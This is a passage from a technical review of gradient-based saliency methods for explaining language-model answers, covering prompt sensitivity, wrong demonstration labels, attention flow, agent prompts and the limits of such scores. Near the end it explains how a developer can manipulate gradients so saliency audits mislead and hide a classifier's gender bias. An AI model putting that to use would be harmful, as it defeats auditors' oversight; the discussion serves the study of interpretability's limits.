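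Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the model's internal vectors for the two versions at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the correct answer $y$. The first-order approximation and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, together give

$$\lvert \log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rvert \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert_2 \, \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert_2$$

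If the gradient has length 5 and the vectors are 2 apart, the log probability can change by at most 10 under the first-order approximation. It might not change at all, because moving at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect. A low bound therefore implies a stable answer where the approximation is good, but the answer may also be stable when the bound is high.

The first factor is a saliency score that differs from the 2024 score in its norm and in using the log probability instead of the logit. Because it uses the log probability, it shrinks when the model is confident in the answer and takes some account of the gap between labels. It would be misleading for a model that was confidently wrong, since the score for the correct answer could be large even though the predicted label was very stable.

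Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient was larger in early layers than in later ones, but the distance between the two versions grew from almost 0 to about 70. The bound rose across the layers in every model. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they trained brought images of the same class closer together.

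These distances aren't directly comparable, because Liu and Chu first scaled every vector for the image classifier to length one, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is only possible without that scaling, so it may partly reflect longer vectors in the later layers.

The paper's appendix also shows that the bound can track actual changes poorly. Liu and Chu repeated the calculation for random digits, which weren't among the lettered options. The bound was higher for the digits than for the options, but the actual change in log probability was much smaller.

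To test the role of the distance, they replaced the model's internal vector for one version of a prompt with the vector from the other version, partway through the computation. On one dataset, the average difference in log probability for Qwen1.5-4B fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 when they did it three quarters of the way through. The same pattern held for all 11 models. This confirms that the effect of rewording passes through these vectors, as expected, since the later layers compute the output from them. The test doesn't show that the gradient predicts the size of the effect.

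Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced. For each question, the score is the share of pairs of prompt versions in which the model is right with one and wrong with the other. If a model is right with 9 of 12 versions, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the score is 0.41. Within each series, models with a higher average bound tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong in their abstract, but the evidence is weak because each series contains only two or three models. Because the bound is a product, the correlation also doesn't show how much the gradient contributes.

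Separate experiments compared how far different edits moved the internal vectors. Typing errors generally had a larger effect than changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and replacing words with synonyms had the smallest effect. Moving an instruction from the end of the template to the beginning had more effect than a minor edit that shifted a few tokens. The paper's main text reports that edits that shift tokens have more effect than swapping one word for a synonym, but its appendix reports the reverse in all cases.

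### Templates, questions and logits

The result closest to the 2024 finding comes from Liu and Chu, who used analysis of variance instead of gradients. This method divides the variation in a number among its possible sources, and they used it to test whether a logit depended more on the template or on the question. In every model except GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, the template accounted for more of the variation, usually by a wide margin, so replacing the template changed the logit more than replacing the whole question did.

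At first sight this is good support for the claim that prompt text matters more than the test input. But variation in one logit can be large without affecting the answer, as in this invented example with two templates and two questions:

| Template | Question | Logit for "A" | Logit for "B" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B |

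The template explains 90% of the variation in the logit for "A", but the answer depends entirely on the question, because template 1 raises both logits by 6 and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Something like this probably happened in the experiment. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask the model to reply with a letter, and others stop after the last option. The first kind makes any letter a likely next token, which would raise the logits of all the options together. The 2024 saliency scores have the same weakness because they are also based on a single logit. The two findings could therefore agree because both reflect how strongly the prompt calls for an answer in a certain format.

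The result also depends on the choice of templates and questions. Twelve templates that differed only in punctuation would presumably explain less of the variation, and a more varied set of questions would explain more. The analysis compares the effects of replacing whole texts, while a gradient describes small changes to one text. Liu and Chu could test whether the prompt matters more for the model's choice by running the same analysis on the difference between the logits of two options.

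## Splits over examples, questions and other prompt parts

Lu and colleagues mostly compared the test input with the text around it, and their averages seem to leave out the solved examples. Other researchers have computed scores for the examples, the words of a question, the instructions in longer requests and the sections of an agent's prompt. Some also altered the prompt or the model's internal vectors and recorded the effect on its answers, which partly checks the scores.

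### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested without gradients how much models rely on the labels in solved examples. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every label with a random one from the task's options. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all of the models, which had between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

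With two options, about half of the random labels are still right, so Min and colleagues also tried examples with only wrong labels. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from correct examples. On classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points in a reversed setup, where the model scores how probable the input is given each label. In the ordinary setup, GPT-J wasn't significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so it had little accuracy to lose.

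Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in the ordinary setup. The examples therefore seem to have helped these models mainly by showing what inputs and answers look like.

Later papers disagree about how much correct labels in the examples matter. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023) calls the claim that they don't matter "not entirely accurate". *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) accepts that models often overlook the pairing of inputs and labels, and treats this as a fault to correct. Its method, which contrasts the model's output probabilities under positive and negative examples, improved results by up to 1.8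 points on average over seven tasks.

The clearest exception is in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, in which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in a set of film-review examples, so that positive reviews had negative labels. The accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, fell from 96% to 73% with four reversed examples and to 17% with eight. Guessing would give about 50%, so with eight examples the model must have followed the reversed labels on most reviews.

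Liu and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that examples override what a model learned in training only in larger models. Size may not be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues also tested a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Reversing all the labels also gives the model a consistent rule to follow, unlike randomizing them.

### Saliency of the reversed labels

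Liu, Xu and colleagues then tested whether reversing the labels in the examples raised or lowered the labels' saliency. They used integrated gradients on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and LIME on text-davinci-002, whose weights aren't public. LIME alters words in the text, records how the output changes and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as saliency scores. Each prompt had four examples followed by one of 20 test reviews. In a second experiment, they replaced the sentiment words in the examples with neutral ones.

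| Change to the examples | GPT-2, integrated gradients | text-davinci-002, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed | Label scores fell for 20 of 20 reviews (p < 0.001) | Label scores rose for 16 of 20 (p = 0.23) |
| Sentiment words made neutral | Original words scored higher than the neutral ones for 20 of 20 (p < 0.001) | Original words scored the same or higher for 9 of 20 (p = 0.17) |

They had predicted that a small model would discount labels that contradict the reviews and a large model would rely on them more. The directions in the first row match this prediction, but only the GPT-2 result is statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the effect of reversed labels on saliency as more noticeable in larger models.

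The significance test for GPT-2 shows that the result holds for other reviews, but not that it would hold for other examples, because all 20 reviews came after the same four examples. Reversing the labels also changes which label is closest to the test review, and this might affect the scores even if the model ignored how the example reviews and labels were paired. GPT-2 did poorly on the task as well, labelling almost every review negative when given eight examples.

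The LIME scores for text-davinci-002 came from a linear model that assigned weights to 20 words but was fitted to only five altered texts per prompt. Five texts are too few to determine 20 separate weights, and many of the scores were zero. Since each language model was scored with a different method, the methods could also explain why the label scores moved in opposite directions.

A third experiment added a short explanation to each example. In GPT-2, the explanation's tokens had a higher mean score than the review's for 16 of the 20 test reviews, but the review's tokens still averaged 90% of the explanation's score. The explanations didn't improve accuracy in any of the models. A segment can therefore have high saliency without improving accuracy, although the explanations may have corrected some answers and introduced errors in others.

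### Scores for attention between tokens

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, also studied the labels in solved examples, but they took gradients with respect to attention weights. In layer $l$, they score the flow of information from position $j$ to position $i$ as

$$I_l(i,j) = \Big\lvert \sum_{h} a_{ij}^{(h)} \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_{ij}^{(h)}} \Big\rvert$$

where $a_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ in that layer gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$, and $E$ is the task's error measure. Suppose one head has a weight of 0.2 and a slope of -3. The product is -0.6, which means that setting the weight to zero would raise the error by about 0.6. If a second head contributes +0.4, the two partly cancel and the score is 0.2. Taking absolute values before adding the heads gave similar results.

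Although this score uses gradients, it is limited, like plain attention weights, to one step of the computation. By layer 30, for instance, the vector at the label "Positive" may contain a summary of the review before it, so a high score there doesn't show that the word "Positive" mattered. With an embedding gradient, the scores for the review's words would include whatever they contributed through the label's position.

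Wang and colleagues applied the score to GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on four text classification tasks with one example per class. In early layers, the flow from the example text to the labels had a high average score. In deep layers, the highest average score was for the flow from the labels to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Wang and colleagues propose that label positions first collect information from the examples and that the model later reads it from there.

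Part of this pattern follows from the network's design. In the last layer, only the vector at the final position affects the answer, so attention between any two other positions has a gradient of exactly zero. The score for flow from text to labels must therefore end at zero. The benchmark was the average over all remaining pairs of positions, most of which also drop to zero in the last layer, so the flow from labels to the final position can easily exceed it. Comparing that flow with the flow from other words to the final position would have been more informative.

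Wang and colleagues got better evidence from a separate experiment, in which they prevented the label positions from receiving information from earlier text in the first five layers. This changed the model's outputs considerably, while doing the same to randomly chosen other words had little effect. They ran the test on both GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and got similar results with labels unrelated in meaning to their classes.

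*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*, uses the same score on LLaMA-7B. In its main task, the model has to answer 0 if a string of random characters has fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. In a second task, the model has to name the capitals of countries. At layer 14, the flow from the examples' answers to the final position scored highest in both tasks. Later examples scored higher than earlier ones in the capitals task but not in the string task.

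They tested the importance of these positions by copying vectors from one run to another. The second run had different strings with random answers, which made its examples useless. Copying vectors from correct examples into its answer positions gave 66% accuracy on one version of the string task, compared with 78% for a normal prompt and 50% for guessing. Copying only the vector at the final position gave 57%, or 61% when that vector was averaged over many prompts. Zheng and colleagues write that copying the answer positions worked better on every task of this type, but on a task about single digits it gave 60%, below the 62% from the averaged vector.

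These results are compatible with those of Min and colleagues. The model can gather useful information about an example at the label's position even if the label is wrong, and Zheng and colleagues note that the answers alone weren't enough for the model to infer the rule. How much a wrong label hurts performance probably depends on whether the model already knows the task. It can judge a film review from its training, but it can learn only from the examples that short strings should get a 0.

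### Question words and written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, usually by including examples that do so. Wu and colleagues expected it to raise the saliency of the words that matter in a question, such as the numbers in a maths problem, but they found lower scores. They marked the relevant words by hand in 50 questions from each of four datasets, and used prompts with eight solved examples, either with or without reasoning.

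Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores became "diluted" because the model had to spread its attention over a longer text. Attention weights add up to a fixed total, but gradients don't, so a longer text doesn't necessarily have smaller gradients. Distance might also explain the drop, because the model's reasoning comes between the question and the final answer, and tokens further from the answer tend to have smaller gradients.

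Scores for the relevant words also varied less with chain-of-thought prompting, both when Wu and colleagues reworded questions about maths and coin flips and when they ran the same question 20 times with random sampling. They conclude that the technique leads models to consider questions in a more stable way.

Smaller scores have smaller differences between them. If two wordings of a question score 10 and 14 with standard prompting, and 1 and 1.4 with chain-of-thought prompting, the gap falls from 4 to 0.4 even though the second score is 40% higher in both cases. Wu and colleagues mention that the chain-of-thought scores cover a much smaller range and take this as further support for stability. Dividing the spread by the average score would show whether anything besides the scale had changed.

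The main model was GPT-J, which is too small to benefit much from written reasoning. With written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on 50 film-review questions but didn't improve on the other datasets. The lower saliency of question words is therefore weak evidence about why written reasoning helps larger models.

### Instructions in longer responses

All the scores so far explain short answers. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied how instructions affect a whole response, such as an analysis of an email's tone. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

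They first calculate gradient times input for every pair of a prompt token and a response token. For each response token, they divide the scores by the highest one, multiply by 10, round up, and discard anything that comes to 7 or less. A prompt token therefore counts toward a response token only if its score is more than 70% of the highest. If $S_{n,m}$ is the remaining score of prompt token $n$ for response token $m$, the token's "importance density" is

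$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left( \sum_m S_{n,m}^4 \right)^{1/4}}$$

A prompt token that counts toward only one response token has a density of 1, however large the score. If it counts equally toward four response tokens, its density is 2.8, and if it counts equally toward 16, its density is 8. So the density mostly reflects how many response tokens a prompt token influences. The paper claims that of two tokens with the same total, the one with the higher maximum gets the higher density. The formula gives the opposite result. For example, scores of 5 and 5 have a density of 1.7, while scores of 10 and 0 have a density of 1.

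The researchers marked the instructions in each prompt by hand and judged whether each response followed them. A response counted as following them if it addressed the request, even if it got facts wrong. The table shows the average density of the instruction words, further adjusted to make different prompts comparable.

| Dataset | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna overall | LLaMA overall |
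|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

The differences are consistent, but individual responses vary a lot, with standard deviations of around 0.5. If the densities are roughly normally distributed, a random Vicuna response that followed its instructions would have a higher density than one that didn't about 68% to 76% of the time, and a random Vicuna response would have a higher density than a random LLaMA response 58% to 67% of the time. Wu, Yao and colleagues report that the usual position of instructions, at the start or end of a prompt, doesn't fully explain the pattern.

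Vicuna's higher density is consistent with the higher relative prompt scores that Lu and colleagues found after instruction tuning, which were much clearer for T5 than for GPT-J. However, each density measures the prompt's influence on the model's own response, and Vicuna and LLaMA wrote different responses. In one example, both models began by repeating an email they were supposed to analyse, but only Vicuna went on to analyse it. A response that does the task may have more words that depend on the instructions simply because of its content. Scoring both models on the same response would show how much of the difference comes from training.

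### Sections of an agent's prompt

A language model can also act as an agent that repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. Aissi, Romac and colleagues tested such agents on simulated household tasks in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024). Their prompts had four sections: the goal, the possible actions, an observation of the surroundings, and an inventory of what the agent was carrying. They wrote each prompt in four formats: plain lines, plain lines in a different order, lines with tags, and ordinary prose.

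One study used integrated gradients to explain the probability of an agent's most likely action and averaged the scores by prompt section. Before any extra training of Flan-T5 with 78 million parameters, the possible actions scored highest in both the plain and tagged formats, while the inventory scored highest in the format with a different section order. The plain and tagged formats share the same order, so a section's position may matter more than its content.

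Training the model through trial and error on the plain format raised its success rate on that format to over 90%, but the rate was more than 30 points lower on some other formats. In the plain format, the goal now had higher saliency than the possible actions, while different sections had high saliency in other formats. Aissi and colleagues link these differences in saliency to the differences in success.

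Another of their results weakens that link. When they trained the model on all four formats, its success rates on the household tasks no longer differed significantly between formats, but its saliency still did. The model could evidently do about equally well with different splits. A further training method pulls together the model's internal vectors for the same situation in different formats. It made both success and saliency more uniform, but it changes the vectors directly, so the similar gradients could be a side effect.

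Before averaging, Aissi and colleagues also removed the 5% of tokens with the highest scores from each section, to reduce noise from irrelevant tokens. This may have removed much of the signal too. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total score in the small Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. These percentages don't carry over to Flan-T5, because the models and tasks are different, but they show how much a filter of this size could discard.

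### Scoring only the content

Singh and Chaudhary asked the two Phi-3 models whether a piece of text came from a test of the model or from real use. They put instructions around the text to answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment". For the score, they calculated integrated gradients of the difference between the two words' logits, using 50 points on the path from a zero baseline to the input. As with Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores, anything that raises both logits equally has no effect on the score.

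They then set the gradients for the instruction tokens to zero, so that only the text under judgement received scores. The model still reads the instructions, and its answer still depends on them. This masking makes sense for finding which words lead a model to classify a text as a test, but it discards the instruction gradients we would need to compare the instructions with the test input.

The mask also changes what the percentages mean. Suppose the instructions would have received 60% of the total score without the mask. A group of tokens with 70% of the remaining score would then have only 28% of the total. The finding that a few tokens dominate in Phi-3 Mini therefore applies to the judged text and not to the whole prompt.

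### Comparing the results

In these studies, a segment's saliency depends on the rest of the prompt. Question words scored lower when reasoning came before the answer, and the section with the highest saliency in the agent's prompt changed with the format. It is therefore risky to say that a model generally relies on its instructions or its input, since the same model may give a different split for another layout. The two studies of attention between tokens both found that label positions hold information from the examples that the model uses to answer. Both support this with experiments that change the model's internal computation, but the effects appeared at different depths. Blocking the label positions mattered in the first five layers and hardly at all in the last five, while copying vectors into the answer positions restored accuracy in the middle layers.

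Beyond that, the numbers are hard to compare, because they measure different things.

| Study | Output explained | Score | What the reported number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Sentiment label | Integrated gradients or LIME | Mean score of selected words |
| Wang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues | Error on the task | Attention weight times its gradient | Flow between positions in one layer |
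| Wu and colleagues | Final answer token | Two gradient scores, each with a contrastive version | Mean absolute score of relevant question words |
| Wu, Yao and colleagues | Every response token | Rescaled gradient times input | Roughly how many response words a token influences |
| Aissi and colleagues | Probability of the likeliest action | Integrated gradients | Mean section score without the top 5% of tokens |
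| Singh and Chaudhary | Difference between two logits | Integrated gradients | Share of the score in the top tokens of the judged text |

Reversing the labels lowered their scores in GPT-2, while the flow from label positions dominated the deep layers of GPT2-XL. The first result concerns the label words themselves and the second concerns everything the model has stored at their positions, so the two need not conflict. No formula converts one score into the other, so a comparison would require computing both for the same model and prompts. GPT-J would be a practical choice, because Lu et al. and Wu et al. have published embedding-gradient results for it, Wang et al. have blocked its label positions, and Min et al. have measured how wrong labels affect its accuracy.

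## Why a gradient score can mislead

Even a correctly calculated gradient can mislead about what an answer depended on. It can be close to zero for the word that determined the answer and large for text that nobody would change. Small invented functions can show how this happens and how it could distort a comparison between the prompt and the test input.

### Saturation

Suppose a model's probability of "positive" depends on one word in a review through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends:

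$$p(a) = \sigma(10a - 4), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is 1 when the word has its real embedding and 0 when we set the embedding to zero. The probability is 0.998 with the word and 0.018 without it, so the word determines the answer. But the slope at $a = 1$ is only about 0.025, because the curve has flattened out by then. Gradient times input would give the word a score of about 0.025, while integrated gradients, which averages the slopes from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$, would give it 0.98. Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because a plain gradient can shrink when the model is confident, even for a token that is critical to its decision.

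Lu and colleagues computed gradients of the logit, which in this example is $10a - 4$, with a slope of 10 everywhere. This avoids flattening at the output, but functions inside the network can still flatten. Suppose an early layer computes $h = \sigma(10a - 4)$ and the logit is $8h + b$, where $a = 1$ comes from the first word and $b = 1$ from the second. The logit's slope is about 0.2 for the first word and 1 for the second. Yet setting the first word to zero lowers the logit by 7.8, while setting the second to zero lowers it by only 1.

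Saturation could therefore make the test input look least important on the items where it decides the label most clearly. It could also lower the score of an answer stated in the prompt. The zero_b prompt contains "The answer is 1.", and on CoLA this statement scored well below the prompt's average, although a model that copies the digit depends on it completely. Saturation is one possible reason, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

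### Locality

A gradient describes how the logit responds to tiny changes in a word's embedding, but replacing the word can change the embedding a lot. Suppose the logit is $4x - x^2$, where $x$ is the embedding, simplified to a single number. The word in the text has $x = 1$, which gives a logit of 3 and a slope of 2. Based on that slope, replacing it with a word at $x = 4$ should raise the logit by 6, but the logit actually falls from 3 to 0.

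Feng and colleagues argue that such errors can grow with the number of layers in a model. They add that contrastive gradients have the same weakness, because the difference between two logits can be as nonlinear as the logits themselves.

A slope also doesn't account for how much a token varies between items in the dataset. Suppose the field name "ANSWER:" has a slope of 30 and a word in the test sentence has a slope of 5. The field name is identical in every item, while the test word's embedding typically differs by 2 from one item to the next. To a linear approximation, the test word moves the logit by about 10 between items and the field name doesn't move it. Prompt tokens could therefore have the higher score in every item even if only the test sentence caused the model's labels to differ between items.

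The slope at "ANSWER:" is relevant to someone who might change the layout, at least for small changes, but it can't explain why one sentence got a 0 and another a 1.

### Missing sign

A gradient norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an input supports a label or counts against it. Suppose the logit for "0" minus the logit for "1" is $3u + 2v$, where $u = 1$ comes from the solved examples and $v$ comes from the test sentence. If $v = 1$, the total is 5 and the sentence supports the answer "0". If $v = -1$, the total is 1, so the model still answers "0" even though the sentence supports "1". In both cases the gradient norm is 3 for the examples and 2 for the sentence, which gives the sentence a share of 40%.

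A researcher who suspects that a model answers 0 only because most of the solved examples ended in 0 needs to separate these two cases. Averaging over more items wouldn't help, because the norm is positive for every item.

Signed scores do separate them, but the sign depends on the baseline. The sentence with $v = -1$ contributes $-2$ when measured from zero and $+2$ when measured from a baseline of $v = -2$.

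### Interaction

An instruction's effect on the output often depends on the text it applies to. For example, the question "Is this acceptable?" can't be answered without a sentence to judge, and nothing in the sentence alone indicates that the answer should be a digit. The simplest function with this property is the product used earlier to illustrate completeness, $f = ab$, where $a$ stands for the instruction and $b$ for the test input. Each segment's gradient equals the other segment's value, so with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the instruction has 60% of the total gradient. If we double $b$ to 6, the instruction's share rises to 75%, even though only the input has changed.

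Setting either segment to zero removes the whole output of 6, so each could claim full credit. Complete scores have to divide the 6 between them, but the division depends on which segment we raise from zero first:

| Rule | Instruction | Test input |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both from zero together (integrated gradients) | 3 | 3 |
| Raise the instruction from zero first, then the input | 0 | 6 |
| Raise the input from zero first, then the instruction | 6 | 0 |

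The function itself doesn't favour any of the three.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, avoid the problem by reporting joint effects separately. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner. For a set of words $S$, they define the interaction as

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

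where $v(x_{S'})$ is the model's output when every word outside $S'$ is masked. For the product, the joint interaction is $6 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 6$, and each segment's individual effect is zero.

They used this to study small changes to the layout of multiple-choice questions. In a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to -0.06. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions in their case studies changed sign or at least roughly doubled or halved. How a model combines the words of a question may therefore depend on the layout even when its answer doesn't, which is another reason not to apply a split measured on one template to another.

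The paper also compares 50 models with public weights. Its instability score is the average size of the changes, each divided by the interaction's average size, and models averaged from 1.27 to 1.75. An interaction that keeps its sign has to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5 to score 1.27, so even the most stable model had large changes. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were generally more stable, and adding a single solved example improved stability considerably.

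Qin and colleagues take the fact that the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked text as evidence that they are the model's inference patterns. But the formula guarantees this match for any function, so the match alone doesn't show how the model computes its answer. Random error is another concern. An interaction between ten words combines 1,024 outputs, and independent random errors in those outputs would produce an error about 32 times as large in the interaction. This may partly explain why interactions between many words were the least stable, although the paper's extraction method favours a small number of large interactions and might reduce the noise.

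The method also treats the template as fixed background and calculates interactions only between words in the question and options. It therefore shows that the template affects how the model combines those words, but it doesn't directly measure the joint effect of an instruction and an input.

### Tests with random weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps of images change when the model does, because a map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

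Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps however many layers had random weights. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of scores by absolute value was still similar. But the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. Multiplying by the input puts the image itself into the map, which makes a map of absolute values look convincing even for an untrained network. This is a reason to be cautious about segment scores that sum absolute values of integrated gradients, though the experiments covered only images.

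Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may have produced the failures. If an image contains a single centred object, a random network's map may highlight that object, as a correct map should. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. In another, it saw two objects side by side, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps highlighted the relevant object.

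Their evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, but their point about task choice is sound. They accept that a saliency method should depend on the model and doubt this requirement is strict enough to choose between methods. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is correct.

The equivalent test for a prompt would compute the segment split for the same network with random weights. Such a network can't follow instructions, so any lead for prompt tokens would have to come from the architecture, the token positions or the embeddings. Lu and colleagues don't report this test. The large gap between T5 and Flan-T5 shows that the split depends on what a model has learned, but we don't know how much of the prompt's lead would remain without training.

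### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Both integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others, have these two properties.

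The theorem applies when someone uses a score to decide between two descriptions of the model near an example, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls with it". No rule based on the score can guarantee a detection rate higher than its worst-case false alarm rate, so no rule has a better guarantee than flipping a coin.

Suppose two models each take one input $x$, with the baseline at $x = 0$ and the example at $x = 1$. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. A complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models, because the output is 1 higher at the example than at the baseline. The score therefore can't show that a small increase in $x$ would raise A's output and lower B's.

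The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the example, that the baseline lies at least partly outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions like B. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition. But the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images.

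According to the paper, for very simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score also differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ in at least a quarter of cases. The stated conditions don't seem sufficient for this, because the frequency of disagreement depends heavily on the baseline. With $n = 2$ and a baseline with mean zero and mean square 0.6, the signs disagree for about 30% of models. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, which also meets the conditions, they disagree for only about 2%.

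The main theorem doesn't apply to the gradient norm that Lu and colleagues used, because gradient norms aren't complete. The paper also proves that the gradient can always be used to determine whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided the changes to the input are small enough. This is limited reassurance for text, because switching to even the nearest real word may be a much larger change than the proof covers.

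A defender of integrated gradients could answer that it measures the total difference from a baseline and was never meant to predict small changes. This defence is reasonable if users interpret the scores that way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. Assuming a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, they calculate that in one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms.

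*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, makes the related claim that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument relies on there being several models whose rankings conflict, so it seems less relevant to a split computed for one fixed language model.

### Disagreement between methods

Saliency methods often produce different results for the same model and input. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and used the interviews to develop measures of disagreement. 84% of the interviewees said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The problem is therefore familiar to practitioners, but the interviews did not measure how often two methods would disagree about a prompt.

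Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, since they may measure different things, as gradient norm and gradient times input do. But a claim that the instructions account for, say, 75% of an answer has no meaning unless it names the method used.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and retraining produces a different model from the one we wanted to explain. The paper leaves open how valuable explanations are and treats them as one signal to use alongside other checks.

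### Manipulated gradients

A developer can change a text model's gradients almost completely while leaving its predictions alone. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this to classifiers based on BERT, an earlier language model. They trained a small second network to give nearly equal scores to all labels but have very large gradients at chosen tokens, then added its outputs to the original classifier's.

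A term added to a model can dominate its gradient while barely changing its output. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never moves more than 0.001 from zero, but its slope can be as large as 10. If we add it to a model with a slope of 1, the gradient mostly reflects the added term.

In one version, the second network had large gradients at the first word. The table shows the first word's average share of total saliency in a sentiment classifier.

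| Method | Original model | Manipulated model | Manipulated, with the original's gradients reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (absolute value) | 6.2% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0% | 58.9% | 87.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 3.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |

The manipulated model in the middle column was as accurate as the original (92.8% and 92.7%), and the manipulated and original models gave the same label for 99% of reviews. The manipulation affected integrated gradients least, because this method must give identical scores to two models that agree on every possible input, and these models nearly did. For the last column, the researchers also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients of its own, which affected integrated gradients as well.

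The first word of the grammaticality prompt is "SENTENCE", a field name. The same manipulation would therefore move most of the saliency into the prompt segment while barely changing how the model labels sentences, so the labels evidently don't determine how saliency is split between segments.

The attack requires a developer who can alter the weights and wants to mislead an outside auditor. Wang and colleagues also used it to hide gender bias in a classifier that sorted biographies by profession. They don't show that ordinary training produces gradients like these, and there is no reason to suspect that the public models in the 2024 study have them. The result is a much stronger argument against relying on gradients in an audit than against using them to study a model whose developer has no reason to mislead anyone.

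### How people read saliency

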